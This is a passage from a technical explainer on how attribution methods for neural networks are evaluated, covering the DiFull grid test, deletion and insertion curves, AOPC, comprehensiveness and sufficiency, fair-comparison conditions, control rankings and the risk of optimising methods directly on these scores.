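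Nothing in the other photographs can affect this output, so any attribution there is wrong. Blanking pixels would give a weaker guarantee, since a blank patch is still part of the input and a network may respond to its shape or position. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class whether or not the output depends on it.

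DiPart, a less strict version, sends the whole grid through the convolutional layers together but keeps the separate heads. Some information can then cross the borders between photographs, because a feature near a border depends on pixels on both sides. This is closer to how networks normally work, but the guarantee is weaker.

Rao and colleagues tested the methods on two-by-two grids with two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, using photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They computed 2,000 attributions per method in each setting, and applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

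| Method | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Close to chance at the input, very good at the last layer | Almost perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor at early layers, very good at the last layer | Worse than on the grid game at the last layer |
| Occlusion | Improves towards the last layer | Good at every layer |
| RISE (averages over many random masks) | Poor | Poor |

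Grad-CAM's result is the clearest example of a misleading hit. When the same class appeared twice, Grad-CAM highlighted both copies, though only one could influence the output. Its weights are the same at every position, so it highlights a feature wherever it occurs. The ordinary pointing game would never reveal this error, because a peak on any labeled object of the class counts as a hit. The result is also a counterexample to the argument that agreement with human boxes must reflect what the model relied on, because the network detected the second copy and the map highlighted it, but the output didn't depend on it.

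The gradient methods score almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient is exactly zero for any input that has no connection to the output. They would pass even if the scores they gave to pixels inside the right photograph were noise. RISE fails because it scores a pixel by the outputs of all the random masks that leave the pixel visible, and pixels in an irrelevant photograph share masks with pixels that matter.

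Blurring an attribution map can improve its localisation while making it slightly less faithful. On VGG11, heavy blurring of integrated gradients at the input raised its grid game score above that of Grad-CAM at the last layer. On DiFull, the blur lowered the score slightly because it spread attribution across the borders into photographs that could not have influenced the prediction.

DiPart gave similar results to DiFull for all the methods, so the findings don't seem to depend on cutting the connections completely. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a longer version of the study, found the same patterns across seven convolutional networks. Rao and colleagues also added layer-wise relevance propagation, which did best of all the methods on the grid game under one choice of propagation rules but badly at the input under others. They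 warn that one can rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that this method gives high scores to pixels with no influence.

DiFull doesn't test whether the attribution inside the right photograph is correct. A map that puts all its attribution on a patch of sky above the dog scores 1, just as in the grid game. Rao and colleagues therefore describe the test as a coarse sanity check, which a faithful method must pass but an unfaithful one can pass too. DiFull also tests the method on a rewired network, so it doesn't directly show whether the original network used the tap or the sink in an ordinary photograph.

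### Removing pixels inside and outside the target

To answer that question for an ordinary image, one can intervene on the object and the context separately. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, do this for semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. They take one class in each image, the one that covers the most pixels apart from the background, and use the human outline of that class as the target. The model's score s is the average probability that it gives to the class over the pixels in the target. They then make two separate edits:

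1. Replace the highest-scored 20% of the pixels inside the target with the mean value, and compute the target deletion drop, (s − new s) / s.
2. Starting again from the original image, do the same with the highest-scored 20% of the pixels outside the target. The result is the off-target deletion drop.

If s falls from 0.80 to 0.50 after the edit inside the target, and from 0.80 to 0.76 after the edit outside it, the drops are 37.5% and 5%. In the benchmark, a large drop from the inside edit counts as a sign that the map found pixels that matter. A large change from the outside edit, in either direction, counts as "leakage". The benchmark divides the second figure by the first to give a single ratio, here about 0.13.

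Sakib and colleagues compared four methods on two datasets and three networks. Two were gradient methods related to Grad-CAM. The third covered the cells of a grid one at a time and recorded the fall in s. The fourth, their own, combined the third with one of the gradient maps. The covering method had the largest target drop and the smallest off-target drop. This is unsurprising, because it scores regions by almost the same operation that the benchmark uses to test them. The combined method had a larger target drop than both gradient methods in every run that allowed the comparison. But when Sakib and colleagues started from a blank image and restored the highest-scored target pixels, a pooled Grad-CAM variant came first on both datasets, so the ranking depends on whether the test removes or restores pixels.

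The off-target drop is hard to interpret. On one dataset, the absolute off-target drop for the other gradient method was about 2.57 with one network, against 0.27 and 0.12 with the other two. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so a value of 2.57 must include images in which covering the surroundings made the model several times more confident. The covered pixels had been evidence against the class or had interfered with its detection. The two edits also differ in size when the target is small. If an object fills a tenth of the image, the edit inside the target covers 2% of the image and the edit outside covers 18%, so the outside edit would probably have a larger effect even with a poor map. The X-ray test avoids this by using rectangles of equal size.

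Calling the off-target drop "leakage" again assumes that the model should have used only the object. Suppose a segmentation model recognises boats partly by the water around them. A faithful map gives the water high scores, and covering the water lowers the model's confidence in the boat. The benchmark would count this against the map, as the pointing game does with the tap. The two drops are still more informative than a hit or a miss if one reports them separately and treats a large off-target drop as evidence that the model uses the context. That isn't a fault in the map, though it may be one in the model.

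## How does a suppression test work?

Sakib and colleagues used a human outline to decide where to blank pixels. An ordinary suppression test needs no outline, because the attribution determines which parts to blank. An evaluator who has a trained model, a set of inputs and an attribution for each prediction takes these steps:

1. Rank the parts of one input by score. A part can be a pixel, a square tile, a word or a time step.
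2. Choose a budget, such as the highest-scored 10% of the parts.
3. Put a replacement value, such as zero or grey, in place of either those parts or all the others.
4. Run the model on the altered input without retraining it.
5. Record the output for the original prediction.
6. Repeat for other budgets and other inputs, and average the results.

The "output" in step 5 can be one of several quantities, and for image classifiers it is often the probability of the predicted class. *TimeREISE* (2022), a study of attributions for time series, used the share of correct answers. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), which tests attributions for language models, uses quantities such as the raw score of the token (roughly, the word) that originally came next. It divides each quantity by its value for the intact input.

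A suppression test can rank inputs differently depending on whether the evaluator records the class score or the predicted label. Suppose the score for "dog" is 3a + 2b, the score for "cat" is 3a + 1, and both inputs are 1. The model predicts "dog", by 5 to 4. Input a contributes most to the dog score, so an accurate attribution for "dog" ranks it first. But zeroing a leaves the prediction at "dog", by 2 to 1, while zeroing b changes it to "cat", by 4 to 3. Input a therefore matters more if the evaluator records the dog score, and b matters more if the evaluator records the label. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that this mismatch arises because the ranking uses contributions to a single class, while the label depends on the scores of all the classes.

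### Keeping parts and removing parts

Step 3 allows both a removal test and a keep-only test. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog", and the budget is 10%. If removing the highest-scored tenth of the image lowers the probability to 0.20, the prediction depended on something in that tenth. If keeping only that tenth leaves the probability at 0.85, the tenth is nearly sufficient for the prediction.

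Sarpong and Commey call overwriting inputs with reference values a hard intervention, so passing either test supports a causal claim about the model. That claim holds only for the model, budget and replacement value tested. Passing the removal test is evidence about the blanked parts as a group, and some of them may have contributed nothing. Passing the keep-only test doesn't show that the prediction depended on the kept parts when the image was intact, because other parts might have been enough too, as can happen when a model outputs the maximum of two inputs.

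Passing a suppression test means little when the budget (the share of the input blanked or kept) is large. Blanking 90% of a photograph will ruin most predictions, and keeping 90% will preserve most of them, whatever the ranking. A result becomes informative when the budget is small or when a control ranking, such as random order, does clearly worse at the same budget.

### From grey squares to deletion curves

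Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of that breed dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". This procedure, called the occlusion method, produces an attribution. Zeiler and Fergus also used the square to check another visualisation, which showed the image structure that activated a given feature map. When they covered that structure, the feature map's activity fell. A suppression test extends this kind of check from one region to a whole ranking of inputs.

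An early version, called pixel flipping, switched the pixels of black-and-white images one at a time in order of score. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) generalised it to colour photographs by overwriting squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the highest-scored square. The paper tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets, overwriting 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeating the random replacement ten times. Overwriting squares in the order given by layer-wise relevance propagation lowered the model's output fastest on all three datasets.

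On one of the datasets, the gradient did worse than a random order of squares. The classifier's training images came from a different collection of scenes, and Samek and colleagues suggest that this made its gradients unreliable on these photographs. They also point out that a gradient describes the effect of a small change in a particular direction, while their test replaces whole regions with arbitrary values. A method can therefore score low on a suppression test because it measures badly or because it measures something else.

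In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) added a matching test that builds the image up, and named the two tests deletion and insertion. For the deletion curve, the evaluator sets pixels to zero in descending order of score until the image is blank, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. For the insertion curve, the evaluator starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A map scores well if it has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a measure that, unlike the pointing game, didn't penalise a map for marking context that the model had used.

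Deletion and insertion are still standard for images, and some researchers now optimise them directly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce maps with a low deletion area and a high insertion area for a given classifier. The training method relies on both areas depending only on the order of the scores. An attribution of (3, 2, −1) gets the same result as one of (100, 1, 0), so a suppression test can't show whether the top input mattered slightly more than the next one or a hundred times more. A method optimised for the test may also find single pixels that disturb the classifier instead of the evidence it normally uses. Schinagl and colleagues had to guard against this, for example by ranking regions instead of pixels during training.

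### The curves for a three-input model

A model with three inputs can show how the curves work. Its score for a class is 3a + 2b − c, all the inputs are 1, and the replacement value is 0. The full input scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and the blank input scores 0. The table compares an attribution that ranks the inputs a, b, c with one that ranks them a, c, b.

| Inputs removed or restored so far | Deletion, order a, b, c | Insertion, order a, b, c | Deletion, order a, c, b | Insertion, order a, c, b |
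| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | −1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

The mean of each column is a proxy for the area under the curve. The order a, b, c, which matches the inputs' true contributions of 3, 2 and −1, does better on both measures, with a lower deletion mean and a higher insertion mean. The two attributions score the same at a budget of one input because both rank a first, and they differ only at a budget of two.

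Keeping only a and b gives a score of 5, higher than the full input's 4, because c counts against the class. This also happens with real images. Fong and colleagues searched a photograph of a porcupine for regions that preserve the score, and a region covering about 15% of the image, with the rest blurred, scored higher than the whole photograph. In the occlusion maps in *Grad-CAM* (2016), covering some parts of a picture of a cat and a dog raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because those parts were evidence for a competing class.

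The highest output is therefore not always the closest to the original. In the example, keeping a and b overshoots the original output by 1, while keeping a alone falls short by 1. An evaluator who rewards high output will prefer the pair, but one who rewards closeness to the original will rate the two equally. The signs of the attribution scores also matter. If the weight of c were −2.5, an attribution that reported only the size of each contribution would rank c above b, and its curves would be worse as a result.

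### Many names for two tests

These tests have a confusing number of names, but nearly all refer to a removal test, a keep-only test or the difference between the two.

| Name | What the evaluator does | Form | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most relevant first (MoRF), most influential first (MIF) | Removes parts from the highest score down | Removal | Output falls early |
| Deletion, pixel flipping | Does the same and takes the area under the curve | Removal | Lower |
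| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Does the same and averages the fall from the original output | Removal, in its first use | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the highest-scored parts and records the fall | Removal | Higher |
| Least relevant first (LeRF), least influential first (LIF) | Removes parts from the lowest score up | Keep-only | Output stays high |
| Insertion | Restores the highest-scored parts to a blank or blurred input | Keep-only | Higher |
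| Sufficiency | Keeps the highest-scored parts and records the fall | Keep-only | Lower |
| Degradation score | Averages the gap between the two orders of removal | Both | Higher |

Removing the least relevant parts first counts as a keep-only test because removing the lowest-scored 80% keeps the highest-scored 20%, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) also points out. With the same replacement value, the curve for this order is the insertion curve read backwards. In the example, removing c, then b, then a gives 4, 5, 3, 0.

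Pixel flipping and AOPC also carry the same information. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) reports the area under the pixel-flipping curve, where lower is better. Samek and colleagues had subtracted each output from the original one before averaging, so that higher is better:

AOPC = mean of [output for the intact input − output after removing the k highest-scored parts], for k = 0, 1, …, L

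For the order a, b, c, this is the mean of 0, 3, 5 and 4, which is 3.0. It equals the original score of 4 minus the deletion mean of 1.0.

In research on text, the usual names are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines both as a fall in the probability of the predicted class. If the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the highest-scored words and 0.80 with those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10. For attributions that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over budgets of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They call these averages AOPC as well, so a reader can't tell which form of the test was used from that name alone.

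Lower sufficiency values are better under this definition, which is easy to misread. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign so that higher is better. The fall can also be negative, as it is for a and b in the example (4 − 5 = −1). DeYoung and colleagues report several negative averages.

The degradation score combines the two orders of removal. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, write it as follows, where LeRF(i) and MoRF(i) are the outputs after removing the i lowest-scored and the i highest-scored parts:

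degradation score = (1/m) × the sum over i = 1, …, m of [LeRF(i) − MoRF(i)]

If the output is a probability, the score lies between −1 and 1, and a random order should score about 0. In the example, where the output isn't a probability, the gaps for the order a, b, c are 5 − 1 = 4, 3 − (−1) = 4 and 0 − 0 = 0, with a mean of 2.67. For the order a, c, b they are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67. If we also count the intact input, where the gap is always 0, the means are 2.0 and 0.5, which equal the insertion mean minus the deletion mean for each order.

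Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, argue for using both orders because neural networks are sensitive to small changes in the input. If a map gives the highest scores to tiles whose replacement disrupts the network, the output can fall quickly even if those tiles hold no meaningful information. Such a map should do worse when the evaluator removes the lowest-scored tiles first, because the highest-scored tiles must then support the prediction by themselves. Baer and colleagues credit Schulz and colleagues with the score, though Samek and colleagues had already defined the area between the two curves in 2015 and used it to compare replacement values.

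Schulz and colleagues also rescale the probability p before computing the score, to make different networks easier to compare:

rescaled output = (p − b) / (t − b)

Here t is the average top probability on intact images, and b is the average output on fully blanked ones. If t is 0.80 and b is 0.05, a probability of 0.425, halfway between the two, becomes 0.5.

### Why redundant evidence can reverse a ranking

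In the three-input example, every insertion value equals 4 minus the deletion value in the same row. The same relation, with the model's output on the full input in place of 4, holds for any model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs and returns 0 for a blank input. In such a model, removing a set of inputs lowers the output by the same amount that adding the set to a blank input raises it. The removal and keep-only tests must therefore rank attributions in the same order if they use the same replacement value and budgets. With those settings matched, the tests can disagree only if the effect of one input depends on others.

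Redundancy is one such dependence. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model that we can describe as a dog detector. It adds 0.7 to its output if at least one eye is visible and 0.3 if at least one ear is visible. One attribution ranks both eyes above both ears. Another ranks the left eye first, then the left ear, the right eye and the right ear.

| Parts removed or restored so far | Deletion, eyes first | Deletion, alternating | Insertion, eyes first | Insertion, alternating |
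| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Three | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The eyes-first attribution scores better on deletion, and the alternating one scores better on insertion. Lowering the output requires removing every copy of the evidence, so a ranking scores better on deletion if it puts the copies together at the top. One copy is enough to raise the output from a blank input, so adding an ear next helps more than adding a second copy. Both attributions describe the model reasonably well, and neither test shows that the lower-scoring attribution is wrong.

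The degradation score, again counting the intact input, is 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16 for the eyes-first order and 0.74 − 0.66 = 0.08 for the alternating order. The eyes-first order therefore does better on this score, but reporting only this score hides that the two tests disagree.

If the detector needed both eyes for the 0.7 and both ears for the 0.3, each test would favour the opposite order. Removing just one eye and one ear would take the output to 0, so deletion would favour the alternating order. Restoring one of each would leave the output at 0, so insertion would favour restoring the eyes first. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order on both versions of the model. The best attainable comprehensiveness was 0.6 when one of each pair was enough and 0.925 when the model needed both, while the best attainable sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.325 and 0.65 respectively. No single order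 reaches both optima for the same model, so even an attribution chosen with full knowledge of the model must miss the best score on at least one test.

The two tests also disagree in real experiments. DeYoung and colleagues scored words by three methods: LIME, the gradient, and the attention weights that a network computes when it combines information from different words. The results for a classifier of film reviews were:

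| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The gradient beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost to it on sufficiency. The gaps are small here, but the same reversal appeared on five of the benchmark's seven datasets. Redundancy is a plausible cause, since a film review often expresses the same opinion several times, though the experiment doesn't test this. On one of the five, a fact-checking dataset, attention's sufficiency was no better than that of a random order, so its win over the gradient there is weak evidence for attention. LIME beat both methods on both measures on six of the seven datasets. The tests also agreed in the original deletion and insertion experiment. Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods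 on two image networks, and both curves gave the same ranking for each network.

Besides redundancy, the shape of a map may affect its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that, on images, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. It attributes this to insertion starting from a black image, where secondary evidence helps. It prefers deletion because the first altered images stay close to the original. That is an advantage, but it doesn't remove the worry of Schulz and colleagues about tiles that merely disrupt the network. The link between shape and test may not extend beyond images, since *TimeREISE* reports that the noisy, spiky maps of gradient methods suited insertion better on time series.

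The same suppression test can favor different methods depending on how many inputs it suppresses. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran pixel flipping on three methods and two image networks, and found that integrated gradients lowered the output by far the fastest at first but then stalled. The start of the curve, which plots output against the number of pixels flipped, is the relevant part for finding the few pixels the prediction is most sensitive to, while the area under the whole curve depends on the full ranking of pixels.

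## What must be held equal for a suppression comparison to be fair?

A model's output after a removal depends on the network, the input, the amount removed and the replacement value, as well as on the attribution. A steeper deletion curve therefore favours one attribution method over another only if everything else is the same. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found little consistency in how researchers calculated these scores, and showed that the differences could change which method ranked first.

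### The same network and the same inputs

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested explanations of networks that classify wafer maps, which show the working and failed chips on a disc of silicon. A vision transformer explained by attention rollout, which multiplies the network's attention weights across its layers, had a deletion area of 0.21 (lower is better). Three other networks explained by Grad-CAM had areas of 0.43 to 0.53. This difference doesn't show that rollout is the better method, because the transformer might lose confidence faster when pixels are removed. To check, Jia and colleagues applied RISE, the method that averages over random masks, to all four networks. The areas then lay between 0.09 and 0.13, so most of the gap seems to come from the explanation methods.

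The same check gave a different result on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, where the deletion area for RISE ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 across the four networks. An evaluator who tested each method on a different network could find a gap of 0.28 between two identical methods.

The mix of inputs must also be the same for each method. For one of the wafer networks with Grad-CAM, the deletion area was 0.87 on wafers without a defect pattern and 0.15 on wafers almost covered in failed chips. That difference is larger than any difference between methods in the study's main comparison, so if two methods were tested on different mixes of wafers, either could rank higher.

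### The same removal

The tests must remove the same share of the input, because the same number of steps can remove different shares. Samek and colleagues removed 100 squares, or 15.7% of a photograph, while Tomsett and colleagues removed up to 100 single pixels, or 9.8% of a 32-by-32 image.

The removed units should also have the same size and shape. Zeroing a tenth of the pixels at scattered points leaves a dog's outline visible, whereas zeroing a solid block of the same area can hide its head. But scattered holes may disturb a network in ways that a block does not. Schinagl and colleagues attribute the success of their method, AHA, partly to its scoring of single pixels, since many rival methods for vision transformers score whole patches. Finer scoring may be an advantage, but putting all maps on a common grid, like the one in the pointing game, would show how much of AHA's lead comes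 from resolution.

Evaluators can track either the class that the network predicted or the correct class. When the network is wrong, the correct class starts with a low probability, which lowers both curves. In the experiments of Schinagl and colleagues, AHA had an insertion area of 0.611 for predicted classes and 0.566 for correct ones. TIS, a method that scores a transformer's patches by removing subsets of them, had 0.638 and 0.597. TIS leads on both targets, but comparing AHA on predicted classes with TIS on correct ones would reverse the ranking. The class must also stay fixed along the curve, because the highest class probability at each step can stay high long after the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen.

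A fair comparison must treat negative scores the same way for every method. Signed methods, such as SHAP and gradient times input, give negative scores to parts that count against the class, while some other methods return no negative scores. An evaluator who removes the lowest-scored parts first therefore starts with counter-evidence for a signed method, but with parts scored as irrelevant for an unsigned one. Tomsett and colleagues found that both signed methods did worse than a random order on this test. Their network was over 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing counter-evidence could hardly raise the output, though the altered pixels could still lower it. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, the signed methods beat the random order. Ranking every method's scores by magnitude would make the comparison more even, but the test would then measure which parts matter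 in either direction.

Ties need a rule as well. Grad-CAM discards negative values, and Jia and colleagues found that it sometimes returned a map of zeros, mostly for wafers without a defect. Such a map contains no ranking, but a sorting routine will still produce one. If the routine breaks ties by pixel position, the evaluator removes pixels row by row from the top, and the result counts toward the method's average. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) specifies a deterministic rule for ties, which makes the result reproducible but still arbitrary. Averaging over several random tie-breaks seems better, because a map of zeros should score the same as a random order.

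### The same outcome, curves and uncertainty

Whether a test measures a class score or the label can change which input matters more, and so can the kind of class score it measures. A network's logit for a class is its raw score before conversion to a probability. For example, if a two-class network gives "dog" a logit of 10 and "cat" a logit of 0, the probability of "dog" is almost 1.

| Removal | Dog logit | Cat logit | Probability of "dog" | Label |
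| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0 | 0.99995 | Dog |
| Patch A | 6 | 0 | 0.998 | Dog |
| Patch B | 10 | 9 | 0.73 | Dog |

Patch A matters more if the evaluator records the dog logit, patch B matters more if they record the probability, and neither matters if they record accuracy. All three measures are defensible, but unless the evaluator names one, it is unclear what the attribution was supposed to predict.

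Reporting a single budget also lets a researcher choose the one that favors a particular method. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, compared ways of searching for a good ranking of image regions. On one set of images with ResNet-101, plain greedy search had a larger insertion area than a version that started from pairs of coarse regions (0.548 against 0.538), but the version with pairs gave the higher output when half of each image was restored (0.766 against 0.760). A researcher could have reported either one as the winner. Plotting the whole curve prevents this and also shows where two curves cross, which the area alone does not.

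Jia and colleagues trained each network with three random seeds and tested 198 images per run. They computed 95% intervals by resampling the 594 results, but warned that these intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of images, not from retraining the networks. To show how much results varied between training runs, they also reported the average for each seed, and these averages had a standard deviation of less than 0.02. Random replacement values, random tie-breaks and attribution methods that sample also add variation.

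The deletion areas in the wafer study had standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.29 across images, as large as many gaps between methods. Evaluators should therefore compare methods on each image and average the differences, which cancels much of the variation that arises because some predictions are easier to destroy than others. Møller and colleagues used a paired test of this kind.

### Control rankings

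Each of three control rankings gives a different reference for judging how fast the output falls.

**Random order** shows how much the score changes when inputs are removed without regard to the attribution. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random orders for every image and plotted each method relative to their mean. This reference made it possible to see that the two signed methods did worse than chance when the inputs with the lowest scores were removed first. A random order should use the same units as the attribution. If a map's highest scores form one solid blob, scattered pixels are a poor control, and a map from another image is a stricter one. In the study by Jia and colleagues, Grad-CAM placed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer for one network. Swapping maps between wafers would have changed the score very little, showing that the maps contained almost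 no information about the individual wafer.

**Input magnitude** shows what an evaluator could get without looking at the model. It ranks each part by how much the removal changes the input:

magnitude score = |value of the part − replacement value|

Zeroing a pixel that is already zero has no effect, so a control that removes pixels in order of magnitude, largest first, has an advantage even though it uses no information about the model. Wafer maps are an extreme case because they usually code background as 0, a working chip as 1 and a failed chip as 2, so this control would remove every failed chip first. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input value, so it may share some of this advantage even if the gradient is mostly noise. Only its lead over the magnitude control counts in its favour.

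Tomsett and colleagues used a related control, a standard edge detector that does not use the network. It did badly when the highest-scored pixels were suppressed first, but when the lowest-scored were suppressed first it was among the best, ahead of SHAP and gradient times input. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and setting those areas to the average colour removes little that the network needs. Without the edge detector in the comparison, a new method with the same result might have been judged faithful.

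**Single-part occlusion** is a baseline that closely resembles the test itself. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) describes removing features one at a time as a direct estimate of each feature's influence. If the removal test uses the same parts, replacement value and outcome, no method can beat occlusion when only one part is removed, because occlusion tests every part and ranks the most damaging one first. If the model also adds up separate contributions from each part, no method can beat occlusion however many parts are removed, because the effect of removing a set is the sum of the single effects. A method that does worse than occlusion has therefore missed something a simple search would find, and one that does better must have captured interactions between parts.

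RISE plays a similar role in the wafer study, where its deletion area was less than half that of the best other method. Jia and colleagues treat it as a reference for audits, partly because it needs 4,000 runs of the network per image. But a method that resembles the test doesn't always score best. On MVTec AD, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where Grad-CAM was used. On one of them, the deletion area was 0.89 for RISE and 0.41 for Grad-CAM. Finer masks did not fix this.

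### Methods that optimise the test

Occlusion resembles the test, but some methods go further and search for the ranking that scores best on it. Let D(a) be the deletion area of a ranking a, and let a* be the ranking with the smallest area. Then

D(a*) ≤ D(a) for every ranking a

This is true by definition, whatever D measures. If a method finds a*, its win on deletion shows that the search worked, not that deletion measures faithfulness. A milder version of this problem arises when researchers tune only their own method on the test score, as can happen with the choice of layer in the pointing game. Tuning on separate images prevents overfitting to the test images, but it still optimizes the method for that score.

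AHA is a clear example because Schinagl and colleagues trained it on the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, then tested it on several other measures. The table shows results for a vision transformer on ImageNet. MDA is an earlier method that optimises both curves separately for each image. "Average drop" is the percentage fall in confidence when the image is multiplied by the map. ROAD is a suppression test that fills gaps with a noisy blend of the surroundings, and MAS also takes the size of the scores into account. For ROAD and MAS, the table shows the difference between the keep-only and removal results on a smaller set of images.

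| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Average drop (lower) | ROAD (higher) | MAS (higher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 0.543 | 0.230 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 0.555 | 0.471 |
| AHA, refined | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5% | – | – |

Plain AHA narrowly beats TIS on deletion and loses on insertion. Training on the right quantity doesn't guarantee a win, because AHA has to predict a ranking for a new image in a single pass. The refined version takes three more optimisation steps on the test image, against the same two curves. It then leads on both with each of the three replacement values in the evaluation (black, average colour and blur), as the inequality above would suggest. The ROAD result is better evidence because AHA wasn't trained on it, although the lead over TIS is small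 and ROAD is still a suppression test. TIS keeps its lead on average drop. MDA's poor result there doesn't prove that its ranking is wrong, because multiplying by a map with mostly low values darkens the whole image.

MDA also does better under its own protocol. On all 50,000 validation images, averaged over the three replacement values, TIS beats MDA by 0.496 to 0.456 on insertion minus deletion. With the replacement values and images from MDA's protocol, which selects 5,000 images on which the network is very confident, MDA wins by 0.624 to 0.565. Both the images and the replacement values changed, so it is unclear which caused the reversal.

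The best evidence for AHA is a test that doesn't use these scores. Schinagl and colleagues retrained the classifier with a small white circle in every picture of sunglasses, so they knew one cue it had learned. The AHA network, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted ordinary features of the class. Refinement against the altered classifier moved the map towards the circle. They show this only in examples and give no success rate, but it suggests that optimising the curves can find a real cue. It also suggests that the fast version may describe the classifier it was trained on rather than the one being explained.

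Møller and colleagues trained a similar method, Ra-NEM, and compared it with eight others on four networks. Ra-NEM had the highest average insertion minus deletion, 0.494. The runner-up averaged 0.455, but over only three of the networks. Ra-NEM came first on three networks and fifth on VGG16, where RISE beat it by 0.139. It was also the most stable under small changes to the input, and its maps changed as they should when the researchers randomised the network's weights. These are useful checks that Ra-NEM was not directly trained to pass.

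The evidence on replacement values is weaker. On one network, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.199 with zeros, 0.163 with noise and only 0.063 with blur. Møller and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods appears stable, but Ra-NEM was trained on all three replacement values. A fairer check would use a value left out of training.

Optimising one curve can also worsen the other. Gu and colleagues search for a fixed number of regions that alone preserve the prediction, then build a full ranking from that set. With ResNet-101, this raised the insertion area of greedy search from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142. With a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. But both measures improved slightly on two models that answer questions about images.

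Møller and colleagues reasonably argue that if we define faithfulness by the two curves, optimising them is the most direct way to get faithful attributions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) agrees that improving a score within the rules isn't mere gaming, because benchmarks exist to encourage such efforts. But it shows that on text, simple methods reached much better and sometimes near-optimal scores without explanations that anyone would reasonably call more faithful, so the scores were not fit to serve as targets. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) adds that a score can lose its validity over time. Even if it tracked quality among older methods, it may not do so among methods built to raise it.

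The defence holds when the user wants exactly what the test measures. Gu and colleagues also look for a single mask that makes a model correct a wrong answer about an image, and they succeeded in 255 of 270 cases with one model and 288 of 300 with another. The corrected answer is the goal here, so it is fair to search for it directly. It is also fair to search for the smallest set of regions that preserves a label on a grey background, provided that the user claims nothing more. The defence fails when people use the score as a proxy for what the model relied on in the intact image, because a search may find inputs that exploit the network's reaction to blanked images. Schinagl and colleagues themselves call deletion and insertion proxy measures. To support a claim about the intact image, an optimised method needs evidence from a test it did not optimise, ideally one with a planted cue like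 the white circle.

### How reliable are the scores?

Even without optimisation, a suppression score may be too inconsistent to rank methods on a single image. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a check from psychological testing, where several raters score the same people. They treated each of 10,000 small photographs as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

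alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

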